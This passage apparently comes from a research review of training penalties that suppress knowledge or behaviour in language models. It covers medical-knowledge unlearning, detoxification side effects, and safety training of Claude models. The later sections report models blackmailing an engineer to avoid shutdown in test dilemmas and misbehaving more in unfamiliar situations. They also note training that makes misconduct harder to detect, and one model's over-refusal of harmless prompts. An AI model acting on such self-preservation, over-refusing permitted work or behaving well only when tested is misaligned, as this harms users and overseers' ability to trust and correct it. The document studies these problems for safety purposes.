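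Suppression became more selective as the models grew. The last row makes this trend look somewhat stronger than it is, because the largest model's penalty steps were three times the size of an ordinary step, compared with five times for the other models. The first three models all used the larger steps and show the same trend, so step size can't be the whole explanation. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and the biology test has only 454 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

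The intermediate view predicts that biology will lose more than subjects that are less similar, and it did. On research abstracts, fields close to medicine, such as immunology and neuroscience, also lost more than the rest of biology. But in the largest model, biology questions lost barely more than questions on other subjects. The penalties' remaining side effects in that model were small and no longer closely followed similarity.

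A larger model doesn't guarantee this precision. Glarou and Jaggi also tried RMU, which modifies a finished model by pushing its internal representation of medical text towards a random one. With the same subtraction, the added loss on biology was 0.22, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.20 times that on medicine, from the smallest model to the largest. The comparison is imperfect because they chose RMU's settings to make medicine hard to relearn and accepted some extra general damage.

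The way the training program averaged gradients mattered even more than model size. Programs usually base each step partly on a running average of earlier gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept one average for ordinary steps and another for penalties. When they used a single average for both in the smallest model, the loss on biology abstracts was 25.60 above that of a model trained on all the text, instead of 0.57. The loss on medical papers was 10.99 above, instead of 0.47, so the harmless subject was suppressed more than the target. The documents were the same in both cases, so similarity between the subjects can't explain the difference. Nearly all of the extra suppression of medicine disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

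The researchers labelled about 71 per cent of the tokens in the penalised documents as medical, so penalising whole documents also penalised the other 29 per cent. When they penalised only the medical tokens, the model's knowledge of biology suffered less, but the model relearned medicine more easily. They suspect that labelling errors were partly responsible.

Relearning the target did not restore the harmless knowledge that had been lost. To catch up on medical papers, the 521-million-weight model needed about 13 times as much medical text as a model that had only the removal. By then, the gap between its loss and that of a model trained on all the text had grown from 0.80 to 1.18 on biology questions and from 0.28 to 0.71 on other subjects, probably because so much narrow training displaced other knowledge. A developer who changed their mind about a penalty could not undo it just by teaching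 the target again.

### When a classifier chooses what to suppress

Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick the medical documents. They point out that if it wrongly picks a harmless document, the model trains against that document too. Such mistakes can disadvantage minority groups, as earlier work on detoxification shows. Detoxification makes a model less likely to write insulting or hateful text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that it also made models worse at continuing text in African-American English and text that mentioned minority groups. They traced the failures to false associations in the datasets of toxic text. If insults often mention a minority, a method that learns from them can treat the mention itself as toxic.

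*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes between a model losing the ability to write about a group and losing the ability to handle text in the dialect its members use. It notes that toxicity classifiers often perform worse on text by or about marginalised groups, and many detoxification methods depended on such classifiers. Some of these methods steered a model's word choice as it wrote, without changing its weights, so not all of them are evidence about penalties in training. They also belong to an earlier generation of models. Llama-3.1-8B's high refusal rate for harmless prompts that mention Jewish people seems to be a more recent, related problem, though it concerns refusals rather than writing quality.

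### Suppression that is too narrow

Training can also change too little, as it did for the alcoholics who gave up whisky but switched to other drinks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained the models on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The rate of misconduct on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's responses also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much training text.

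The improvement did not carry over to automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. A penalty on a model's answers may also change its written reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

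Examples less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and it did better on an audit. The quality of the explanations also mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, misconduct on the test was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

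Other details suggest that the models' good conduct had become tied to features of the training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario was not named Claude. Earlier safety training, which was almost entirely conversations, did not prepare the models well for tasks in which they could use software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations helped, even though none of the conversations required a tool. The Shadel staff had varied their wines and spirits, which should have broadened an aversion in much the same way.

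Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Most of this training used good examples instead of penalties, though the update reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Narrow effects are therefore not specific to punishment, and they still occur.
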